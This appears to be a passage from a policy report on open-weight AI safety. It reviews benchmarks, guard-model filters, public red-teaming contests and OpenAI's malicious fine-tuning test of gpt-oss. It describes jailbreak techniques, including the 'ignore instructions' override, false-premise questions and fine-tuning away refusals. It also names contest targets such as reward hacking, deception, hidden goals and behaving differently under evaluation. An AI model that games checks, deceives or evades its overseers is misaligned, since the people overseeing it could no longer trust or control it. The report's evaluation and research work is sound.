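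Casper and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from earlier research. Inventors of defenses often reported that they withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attacked the defenses, the best held for only several hundred training steps. More durable defenses tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a model that resisted thousands of steps might fail within minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent, but the review draws on many other groups' experiments.

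Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more promising than strengthening refusals, at least for whole scientific fields. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and the effect lasted through thousands of steps of later training. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Filtering worked poorly for simpler traits such as toxicity, however, and OpenAI found its own version ineffective on gpt-oss. A model without the dangerous knowledge can still answer questions about a scientific paper the user gives it.

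*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, recommends that developers build safeguards into the models themselves, but describes the available techniques as early-stage. For now, a regulator should assume that a motivated person can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and should ask what the model can do without them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing this before release.

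### What CyberSecEval measures

The first version of CyberSecEval, the benchmark that Meta cited to the NTIA, tested whether models wrote insecure code and whether they complied with requests for cyberattacks. The insecure-code tests covered 50 kinds of known weakness in eight programming languages, and Bhatt and colleagues found that models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time on average. The requests covered ten categories from a standard catalog of attackers' tactics.

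Later versions of the suite added more tests. *LLMSecCode* (2024), a paper by outside researchers who study secure programming, counts seven by August 2024, including prompt injection and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. In four of the seven, a second language model judges the tested model's answers. This makes the suite easy to rerun, but two teams that use different judges may get different scores for the same model.

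A good score on insecure code matters to a company whose programmers use the model, because they will probably ship fewer flaws. A regulator can't use the score to judge the risk from attackers, who write their own code and don't need it to be secure.

The score for refusing to help with attacks does not show whether a model could help if it stopped refusing. For example, two models might each comply with 5% of requests for malware, although one is an expert programmer that its developer trained to refuse and the other knows so little about malware that it barely needed that training. If someone trained the refusals out of both, only the expert would be dangerous.

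The exploitation tests come closer to what a regulator needs, because they measure whether the model can carry out an exploit. A developer would have to run them on a copy of the model without refusals and give it the software tools an attacker would use. Otherwise, a poor result might only reflect refusals or missing tools.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that the models with the best coding ability were more likely to write insecure code and to help with attacks. Developers therefore can't count on these scores improving as their models become more capable, which is a strength of the benchmark.

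### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Many other safety benchmarks don't have this property. After comparing chat models, Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (a correlation of 81.2%), and ETHICS, which tests whether they recognize everyday moral considerations (82.2%). For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%.

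They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where it was known or could be estimated. The correlations were similar, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 81.6% for ETHICS. A company could therefore improve its scores on these tests by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

Other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. The correlation for jailbreak resistance was between -28% and -43%, depending on the kind of attack, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. The correlation was between -81% and -88% for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues scored models as safer if they knew less, and more capable models knew more.

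Ren and colleagues think companies are especially likely to present capability gains as safety gains when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. They offer this as an observation about incentives and do not measure how often it happens. Their best example is a minor one, involving BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One part of BBQ mostly tests reading comprehension, and the designers included that part for comparison with the part that measures bias. Ren and colleagues write that Google DeepMind and other prominent developers nevertheless reported scores on the comprehension part as evidence of safety.

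A high correlation between capability and benchmark scores doesn't show that capability alone raised the scores, because companies that can afford more computing power can probably also afford more safety training. Ren and colleagues can't separate the two explanations by comparing finished models from different companies. Their figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks they picked, and another selection might have given a quarter or three quarters.

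A more basic objection is that a safety gain from greater capability is still a gain. A hospital would prefer a chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths, whether or not the improvement came from safety research. Ren and colleagues would accept that the chatbot is better, but they object to calling the improvement progress in safety.

A benchmark for open-weight models needs more than a low correlation with general capabilities to be useful to a regulator. Jailbreak tests pass the check that Ren and colleagues propose, but resistance to jailbreaks gives no protection once a user has retrained the model to comply. Tests of hazardous knowledge are more informative because they measure what remains in the weights after the refusals are gone. But they are multiple-choice proxies, and a model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may be no help in a laboratory.

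### The case for these tools

Guard models and benchmarks are still worth the money. Most people who use an open-weight model probably do so through a business's product, and few of them will try to remove the safeguards. For those users, a filter that stops half the harmful replies is much better than none.

Open release has also made guard models easier for outsiders to test. Young left out the commercial moderation services of closed-model companies because their terms of service restrict the adversarial testing he wanted to do. He could test Llama Guard and ShieldGemma without asking Meta or Google for permission, and he could publish unflattering results. Supporters of open release often claim that it allows this kind of scrutiny, and for guard models it does.

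Outsiders can also repair an open filter. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests, each in all three wordings, and tested it on requests it hadn't seen. Its catch rate on the softly worded requests that Gemma would answer rose from 24% to 98%. But it now wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. After Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data, false alarms on indirect wording fell to about 1% and the catch rate was still 89%.

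The repaired filter still flagged about 9% of innocent requests containing words like "kill", such as a programmer asking how to kill a computer process. A further round of training roughly halved that rate. The same method worked on Llama Guard 3. Meta could adopt it for the next version, and businesses using the current one could apply it without waiting for Meta.

Common standards can also build on these tools, but Meta probably overstated how far this had gone when it told the NTIA in March 2024 that MLCommons was standardizing the company's safeguards. Three months earlier, Inan and colleagues had written that no single standard existed for categories of risk. MLCommons was more likely working on ways to describe and measure risks, which could then apply to anyone's filter. It could agree on what counts as a harmful answer about weapons without endorsing Llama Guard as the way to catch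 it.

Meta's categories have had some influence. Karne used Llama Guard's as the written policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges messages against whatever rules the user supplies. A shared list of categories lets researchers compare filters from different companies. A regulator could also use such a list to require businesses to screen for particular harms, and could check whether they do, since a business that deploys a chatbot can be identified and contacted.

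## Public red-teaming contests: DEF CON in 2023 and OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge in 2025

The researchers who tested Llama Guard chose their own prompts and published whatever they found, whereas the organizers of a public red-teaming contest set the tasks and award prizes, often with the developers' help. In 2024, Meta cited to NTIA the 2023 Generative Red Team Challenge, held at the DEF CON hacker convention. OpenAI opened its own contest in August 2025, on the day it released gpt-oss. Thousands of people took part in each contest and found real flaws, but neither contest began until the weights were public.

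### How eight developers came to DEF CON

AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists that runs events at DEF CON, started planning the contest in 2022. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* describes the negotiations with AI developers. A few were interested at first, but they all backed away after ChatGPT came out that November and people filled social media with its mistakes. Staff who knew the organizers trusted them to report flaws privately, but the companies' lawyers and communications teams did not, and by the end of January 2023 the organizers had decided to cancel.

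The contest survived because of a trial run with community college students in March and the support of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On May 4 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI would take part. Cohere and Meta signed up later.

During the negotiations, the organizers agreed to keep the models anonymous and to wait six months before disclosing what participants found. Security researchers commonly wait in a similar way before disclosing software vulnerabilities, so that the maker can fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. But a notice about a software vulnerability names the product, because users need to know whether they are affected. Anonymity protected the developers' reputations and did nothing for users, though the eight competitors probably would not all have taken part without it.

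### Fifty minutes and 21 tasks

The DEF CON contest ran for two and a half days in August 2023. According to the organizers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models on 156 laptops. Each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of the 21 tasks as possible, and the three highest scorers won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

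The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list the participants' tasks, which were to make a model do arithmetic wrong, give away a hidden credit card number, invent a landmark, claim to be human, excuse forced child labor, and explain how to spy on someone. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence led the design, described the contest in the press release as an equal partnership with the AI companies, the White House and civil society groups. The developers therefore helped write the test of their own models.

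None of the tasks specifically involved getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the dangers that President Biden's executive order emphasized that October. In the security tasks, participants tried, for example, to get bad advice about passwords or to persuade a model playing a systems administrator to give them access. AI Village had good reasons for restraint, since many teenagers attend DEF CON and the convention's code of conduct forbids some of the content that participants would have been trying to produce. Still, regulators can't use the results to assess weapons risks.

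Participants could only type messages into a website. By then, anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and fine-tuned it, but that was not part of the contest. In the summary of their final report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organizers call the contest the first public red-teaming event for "closed-source API models". That label fits Llama 2 poorly, but it does describe how participants used it.

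### Results without names

Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House science office that the DEF CON event had shown external red-teaming can be "an effective tool to identify novel AI risks". The article is dated August 29, when the organizers were still analyzing the results.

The organizers had promised a full report for February 2024, but it came out in early April, when *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered it. That was about a week after NTIA's deadline for comments, so Meta couldn't quote the report when it cited the contest. But Meta may well have had its own results. Mislove wrote that the organizers would give the companies the data to improve their models, and the agreed six months ended in February. Meta told NTIA only how many people took part.

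Meta's figure of more than 2,500 participants was slightly higher than the organizers' count of 2,244. About 2,500 people lined up on the opening day, which may be the source of Meta's number. The difference matters less than the fact that participants divided their time among eight developers' models. If the platform split the 17,469 conversations evenly, about 2,200 were with Llama 2.

Outsiders can't isolate those conversations, because the published data doesn't label outputs by developer. According to the summary that OODA Loop reproduces, some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. An average across such different products doesn't show how any one of them performed, and readers can't tell whether Llama 2 did better or worse than its rivals.

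ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that, across the models as a group, 76% of submissions that tried to elicit faulty arithmetic succeeded, compared with 61% for invented geography and 20% for excusing human rights abuses. The familiar trick of telling the model to ignore its instructions failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question that contained a false claim worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

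An ordinary user could do this by accident, so the finding is useful to any business that runs a chatbot. Chowdhury suggested that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about how chatbots confirm their users' misconceptions. Her co-authors on the report included staff of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested. The team said it had worked independently and had sent the report to all its partners for review before publication.

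### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released two open-weight models on August 5, 2025, and opened its contest the same day on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), entrants had until August 26 to submit up to five previously undetected problems with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model. The judges scored entries on the severity and breadth of the harm, novelty, and whether other people could reproduce the problem. Ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each.

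OpenAI was looking for different kinds of flaws from those at DEF CON, including reward hacking (finding a shortcut to a high score without doing the task), deception, sabotage, hidden goals and data leaks. Most of these would hurt people who use the model in good faith, such as a programmer whose assistant pretends to have fixed a bug, and have little to do with the deliberate misuse that most proposals to restrict weights aim to prevent.

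The judging was more independent than a company's review of its own product. Three of the seven judges were OpenAI employees, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. OpenAI still chose the target, the topics and the dates.

The 2025 challenge targeted only gpt-oss-20b, although OpenAI had used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for its own worst-case test before the release. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger has 117 billion and needs 80 gigabytes. Choosing the smaller model probably let far more people enter. But a flaw in gpt-oss-20b may not exist in gpt-oss-120b, and a well-equipped attacker would prefer the more capable model.

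Sources disagree about how many people took part. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a research center whose team placed well, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. Holistic AI, which sells AI risk management software and was one of the ten winners, also reports more than 600 competing teams. A lower tally of 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions may date from before the deadline. If the higher figures are right, most people who signed up never submitted anything, unless the teams were very large. A developer trying to impress an official could cite either "over 5,900" or "over 600", but only the smaller number counts finished work.

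### What the entrants found

Some of the entries that participants have described concerned the order of authority among instructions, which is meant to stop users from overriding rules set by the developer or a business. Others concerned refusals that depended on how users presented themselves, documents that leaked out of the model's working context, and a tendency to perform differently when the model appeared to be under evaluation. MCML's team studied weaknesses in safety mechanisms that rely on the model reasoning about its own rules. Holistic AI concluded that companies must oversee the whole automated system around a model as well as the model itself.

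*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by Durner, describes an entry that is a good argument for open weights. Charles Ye and a teammate found that gpt-oss-20b could mistake text from a user for its own reasoning about policy. They examined the model's internal activity, which only someone with the weights can do, and found that the model represented the two kinds of text alike. The same weakness turned up in o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Several commenters had told NTIA that outsiders could use open models to explain flaws in closed ones, as Ye and his teammate did here.

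Entrants had to describe their methods in a public write-up. In software security, publishing an attack is safest once a fix is out, but no fix can reach every copy of gpt-oss-20b. Still, publication probably gives determined criminals little help, because they can already remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. Businesses that run the model unmodified face more of the risk and would also gain the most from reading the reports.

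Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop in October 2025. When OpenAI launched the contest, it suggested that "every new issue found can become a reusable test", as Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. The entries suit that purpose because the rules required reproducible evidence that anyone could run on the next model. But that statement does not commit OpenAI to reusing them.

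Later that month, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduced two classifiers made by further training the gpt-oss models. OpenAI wrote that it had developed them with feedback from the open-source community, but a regulator cannot tell from so general a statement whether any contest entry led to a repair. A list of the accepted flaws, with each later model's result on each one, would settle the question and cost little compared with half a million dollars in prizes.

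### Why contests can't count failures

The first DEF CON contest rewarded single examples of bad behavior. Its organizers knew this approach was limited, and when AI Village announced a second contest for August 2024, it asked for "real model evaluations" instead. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, the institute's safety classifier.

According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), the 495 participants filed 200 reports, each of which had to show that the model's documentation was wrong. The most common reason the judges sent a report back was that it gave one example of a known kind of failure, which proves little about a system that gives different answers on different tries. At first the judges paid $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw, but so many people submitted single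 jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying for them after the first day.

A researcher who wrote about the event for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single submission by asking OLMo for help with laws that don't exist, which the model confidently summarized. Eight successful prompts with detailed statistics were not enough for the larger bounty, and the judges asked for 20. The finding led to a new warning in OLMo's documentation that the model may accidentally give professional advice. Regulators should look for documented changes like this after a contest, although changing the documentation does not change the weights.

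Figures from the 2023 contest show why single examples are hard to interpret. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The organizers' slides give 45.39%, perhaps because they left out some submissions.) The accepted conversations were 15% of all 17,469. Neither percentage is the chance that an ordinary user will get a bad answer, because participants were trying to get one. They also spread their effort unevenly, with 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and 191 about models that overcorrect for bias.

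Failed attempts to break a model are even harder to interpret. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 580 failures in a row is (1 − p)^580, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.5%. On these assumptions, the 580 failed attempts to make chatbots ignore their instructions would be good evidence that the trick works less than once in 200 tries.

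But the assumptions are false, because contestants used a well-known trick on eight different models, some with extra protection, and each person learned from their previous attempts. An attacker who invents a new approach is not repeating the contestants' attempts, so the calculation gives no upper bound on that attacker's success. Random sampling would solve the problem, but nobody can list all the possible attacks to draw from.

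Keeping complete records helps with part of this. The platform at the 2024 contest logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could run a prompt 50 times and submit only the failures. Gray Swan (2025), a company that ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, a success rate of 3.4%. Such records can be used to compare models that faced the same contestants. But the 3.4% rate doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed outside the contest, since contestants repeat whatever works and abandon whatever doesn't.

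OpenAI's contest had the weakest record of the four, because people could run gpt-oss-20b on their own computers and report only what they chose.

| Contest | Target | Entries | Record of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Models from eight developers, not named in the results | 6,384 submissions | Every conversation |
| DEF CON 2024 | OLMo with its safety classifier | 200 reports | Every prompt and answer |
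| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 22 models, anonymous during the contest | 62,000 successes | All 1.8 million attempts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Over 600 | What entrants chose to report |

A contest also tests only one configuration of model and safeguards. While reading the 2024 reports, the judges discovered that the organizers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more permissively than the judges expected. When the filter caught a harmful prompt, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier than blocking the answer would have. Most reports concerned the filter, which anyone who downloads OLMo can leave out. OLMo is an open model, but the contest platform didn't let participants use its weights to search for attacks. McGregor and colleagues list such access among the improvements they want.

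### Permission to test

Contests also give outsiders permission to test models in ways that might otherwise break a company's terms of service. Someone who deliberately provokes a hosted chatbot may lose their account, but at DEF CON in 2023 the developers provided access that would not shut off when participants repeatedly asked for forbidden content. People who report security flaws in ordinary software often have some protection from prosecution, and McGregor and colleagues write that the culture behind this took decades to build. They think the lack of similar protection, and of proper reporting channels, has held back independent testing of AI models.

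People who test open-weight models depend much less on the developer for freedom to experiment, as Young's tests of guard models showed. OpenAI's contest gave entrants money, attention and a panel of expert readers, but that freedom came from the release itself, so a company can't claim it as a benefit of the contest.

### The charge of theater

Jen Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed OpenAI's contest as "meaningful progress" two days after it opened, but she questioned its scope. OpenAI paid only for new kinds of flaw, which left out familiar harms such as sexual images of children, misinformation, and dangerous attachment to chatbots. She suspected that the contest might turn out to be "accountability theater" because OpenAI hadn't explained how it would weigh the findings or whether they would lead to more than documentation.

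OpenAI responds to the complaint about scope by arguing that subtle and deeply hidden flaws need "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". This is reasonable, since a company can test for known problems with its own staff, and a $50,000 prize for another familiar jailbreak would be a waste. The judges of the 2024 contest found it wasteful to pay even $50 each for them. The argument is a weaker response to the complaint about accountability. Weedon points out that outsiders don't know which flaws OpenAI already considers known, or how it has dealt with them. Excluding known flaws from the contest therefore also keeps them hidden from outsiders.

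She also objected that OpenAI's separate study of worst-case risks concentrated on biology, cybersecurity and "determined attackers" at the expense of harms that are already happening. Regulators may need evidence on both. But determined attackers deserve much of the attention they got in the decision to publish weights, because no filter or later correction will stop them.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the broader accusation of "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. They applied the phrase to the habit of answering every worry about a model's safety by pointing to red-teaming, not to red-teaming itself. They thought this habit did more to reassure regulators than to offer them a solution.

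Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 event at DEF CON. All six found problematic behavior, but none led the developer to hold the model back, and only three led to published examples of the problems. Participants who had less than an hour tended to target whatever was easiest to break, so harder and possibly more serious risks may have gone untested. The researchers also noted that a company's own staff may never recommend stopping a release because of their conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to stop it.

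Feffer and colleagues also write in red-teaming's defense that in every case it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), which draws on Microsoft's red-teaming of more than 100 products, lists among its lessons that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". On this view, a contest is meant to find problems that nobody had thought to measure, so its inability to produce a failure rate is a fair criticism only of people who present it as a measurement.

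The fact that none of the six exercises stopped a release is also less damning than it sounds. Apart from the DEF CON event, they all concerned models whose developers kept the weights private, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Unlike developers of open-weight models, those developers can release a model with known flaws and keep repairing it, which is sometimes the sensible choice.

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing the problems testers find. OpenAI could have run the same contest on gpt-oss-20b a month earlier, giving the weights to a few hundred vetted entrants and stating in writing which findings would delay publication. Fewer people would have taken part and the weights might have leaked, but the judges' verdict could have affected the release.

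## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss and opened its prize contest on August 5, 2025, its researchers trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and then measured its capabilities. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published with the weights.

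Wallace and colleagues thought that developers of open models had been estimating harm in recent releases with the wrong measure, how often a model refused unsafe prompts, and they cited the technical papers on Gemma and Llama 3. Refusal rates describe the model as released, which an attacker can change. The criticism is fair about refusal rates but a little hard on Google and Meta, since Google had fine-tuned Gemma toward harm and Meta had measured whether Llama 3 helped people plan an attack.

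OpenAI had taken the same position in its comment to NTIA's 2024 consultation. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanies the weights, reprints a passage from that comment arguing that testers should try "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". OpenAI roughly followed this recommendation in 2025.

### The imagined attacker

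The attacker in the study has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. He can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but he can train a downloaded copy much further. Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker using OpenAI's internal training system for reasoning models, which is probably better than what most real attackers have.

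An attacker who can afford to train gpt-oss further might also be able to afford to train a similar model from scratch. According to OpenAI, the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within a budget of millions. Failed runs and research would add to the cost, but the assumption that the attacker can't build his own model must depend largely on his lacking the expertise and data.

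The researchers trained the model both to stop refusing unsafe prompts and to get better at the dangerous subject. Removing the refusals was the easier part, and it brought the refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving the model's general ability.

The study covers two of the three areas tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues left out the third, AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, because they judged gpt-oss far from dangerous in this area and doubted that further training would change this. OpenAI ran its self-improvement tests on the ordinary version of gpt-oss, which did no better than the company's closed models o3 and o4-mini.

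### Biology

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on biology material and on searching the web for answers. They then compared its scores on four main tests with those of scientists with doctorates.

| Test | What it asks for | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
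| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | A fix for an error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | A fix for an error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

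A "strong individual expert" here means someone at the 80th percentile of the scientists who took the test. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. Because a model's training data may include published procedures, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, then introduced realistic mistakes. OpenAI kept 52 of the procedures.

The first row of the table best shows why OpenAI had to remove the model's refusals before testing it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored higher than the experts.

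Wallace and colleagues also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its danger threshold. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get out of o3 by tricking it. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than this version on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss instead of the nearly finished one in the study, shows o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge too.

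The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though usually only slightly, and on Gryphon Free Response the differences were within the margin of error. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss clearly outperformed all three both before and after the dangerous training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was already public.

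These tests only indirectly measure the risk that OpenAI defines. Its biology threshold is whether a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The study includes no novices and compares a model with experts on questions that are mostly harmless stand-ins for the hard steps. A direct test would need novices, a control group like the one in Meta's Llama 3 study, and a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

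OpenAI's conclusion also covers chemical weapons, because the framework treats biological and chemical risk as one category, but all the tests OpenAI lists in that category are about biology. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, notes that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also put biology first and did not test chemical risk.

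### Hacking

The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 of the easier exercises and reserved the professional-level ones for the final test. The training produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise. According to OpenAI's model card, the result was three percentage points below o3's.

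They also tried the model on five simulated computer networks, where it had to complete several steps in sequence to reach a goal. Every model they tested scored 0% without help, but the two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored zero unless they received hints, while according to the model card, no model solved any of the networks even with hints.

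The original model never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals gained nothing. When given a web browser, the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its mistakes had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues found it unsurprising that more hacking practice didn't fix these habits, since OpenAI had already trained the model at length to work independently.

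An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far repeated attempts would get him with this formula, in which k is the number of attempts:

success rate (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. A smaller α means attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so each new one adds less. By fitting this formula to their data, they estimated the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set, compared with the 12 that OpenAI's usual measure allows.

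Wallace and colleagues thought 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group using its own machines to search published code for weaknesses, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

### The line that decided the release

OpenAI's threshold, "High", broadly means that a model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after the hostile training. OpenAI separately assessed marginal risk, meaning whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not.

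Wallace and colleagues removed the model's safeguards before testing it, and they had their results while OpenAI could still withhold the weights. This is a different kind of evidence from a toolkit such as Llama Guard, which protects only people who leave it switched on, or the gpt-oss contest, which looked for flaws in a model that was already public. The researchers also published results unfavorable to the company, including a score that rose from zero to above the experts'.

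It is a little less clear that the result could have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision", and they leave the final judgment to a broader process that also considers available safeguards and plausible attacks. OpenAI does not promise in either document to cancel the release if the model reached High. But the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, and OpenAI could offer none for weights that anyone could retrain, so publishing a High result alongside the weights would have been very awkward.

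### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI sent an early draft and unpublished details of its method to three outside reviewers: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of biotechnology; and Daniel Kang, who has published research on AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

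OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, introduced a troubleshooting test that models couldn't have seen before, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of knowledge, so that readers could tell whether a low score was reassuring.

OpenAI explained why it turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best, which OpenAI thought would add little to the partial experiments it had run. Another was to combine the scores of closed and open models to see whether an open model could answer questions that a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions.

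The remaining recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a signal no other test did. According to METR (2025), o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, so keeping the test made a High verdict harder to reach. OpenAI may well have been right to keep it, and TroubleshootingBench, where o3 and gpt-oss also fell short, supports that decision, but the verdict still depended heavily on a single benchmark.

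METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented, but METR counts it as only partly addressed because OpenAI still hasn't published which expert scores a model would have to beat. On the Tacit Knowledge test, for example, all the models beat a strong individual expert but none beat the experts' consensus, so whether the result counts as a safety failure depends on which of the two is the threshold. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had registered them.

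The tallies don't quite agree either. METR says it made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. That leaves five for the other two reviewers, so at most 11 in total could be urgent, not 12. The mismatch probably comes from how people counted, but readers can't confirm that without the full list.

METR openly described the limits of its review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The transcripts it received came from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. That account appeared in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published study and the earlier draft, saying that drafts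 are confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

The review was a better check than having an assessor check a company against its own goals, because the reviewers chose what to criticize and OpenAI reran tests in response. But they reviewed the method, and OpenAI alone judged the result. SecureBio came closest to an outside test of the model, running its own biology evaluations and some manual red-teaming. It found fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 and behind o3 in reliability and depth.

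### Where the estimate could be wrong

If OpenAI's researchers had trained the model clumsily, the worst-case test would have made a dangerous model look safe, and a company that wants to release a model has no commercial reason to try harder. The main check on this was METR's four urgent requests about bringing out the model's full abilities, all of which OpenAI met. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may still have failed to bring out those abilities, because their training sets were small and their supporting software was simple. In the hacking exercises, for example, they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real programs. The model card adds that the model's hacking scores are probably lower bounds.

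A model's abilities can also grow after release, as Google had warned NTIA. gpt-oss's weaknesses in hacking were mostly in managing long tasks, and better software around a model can help with that.

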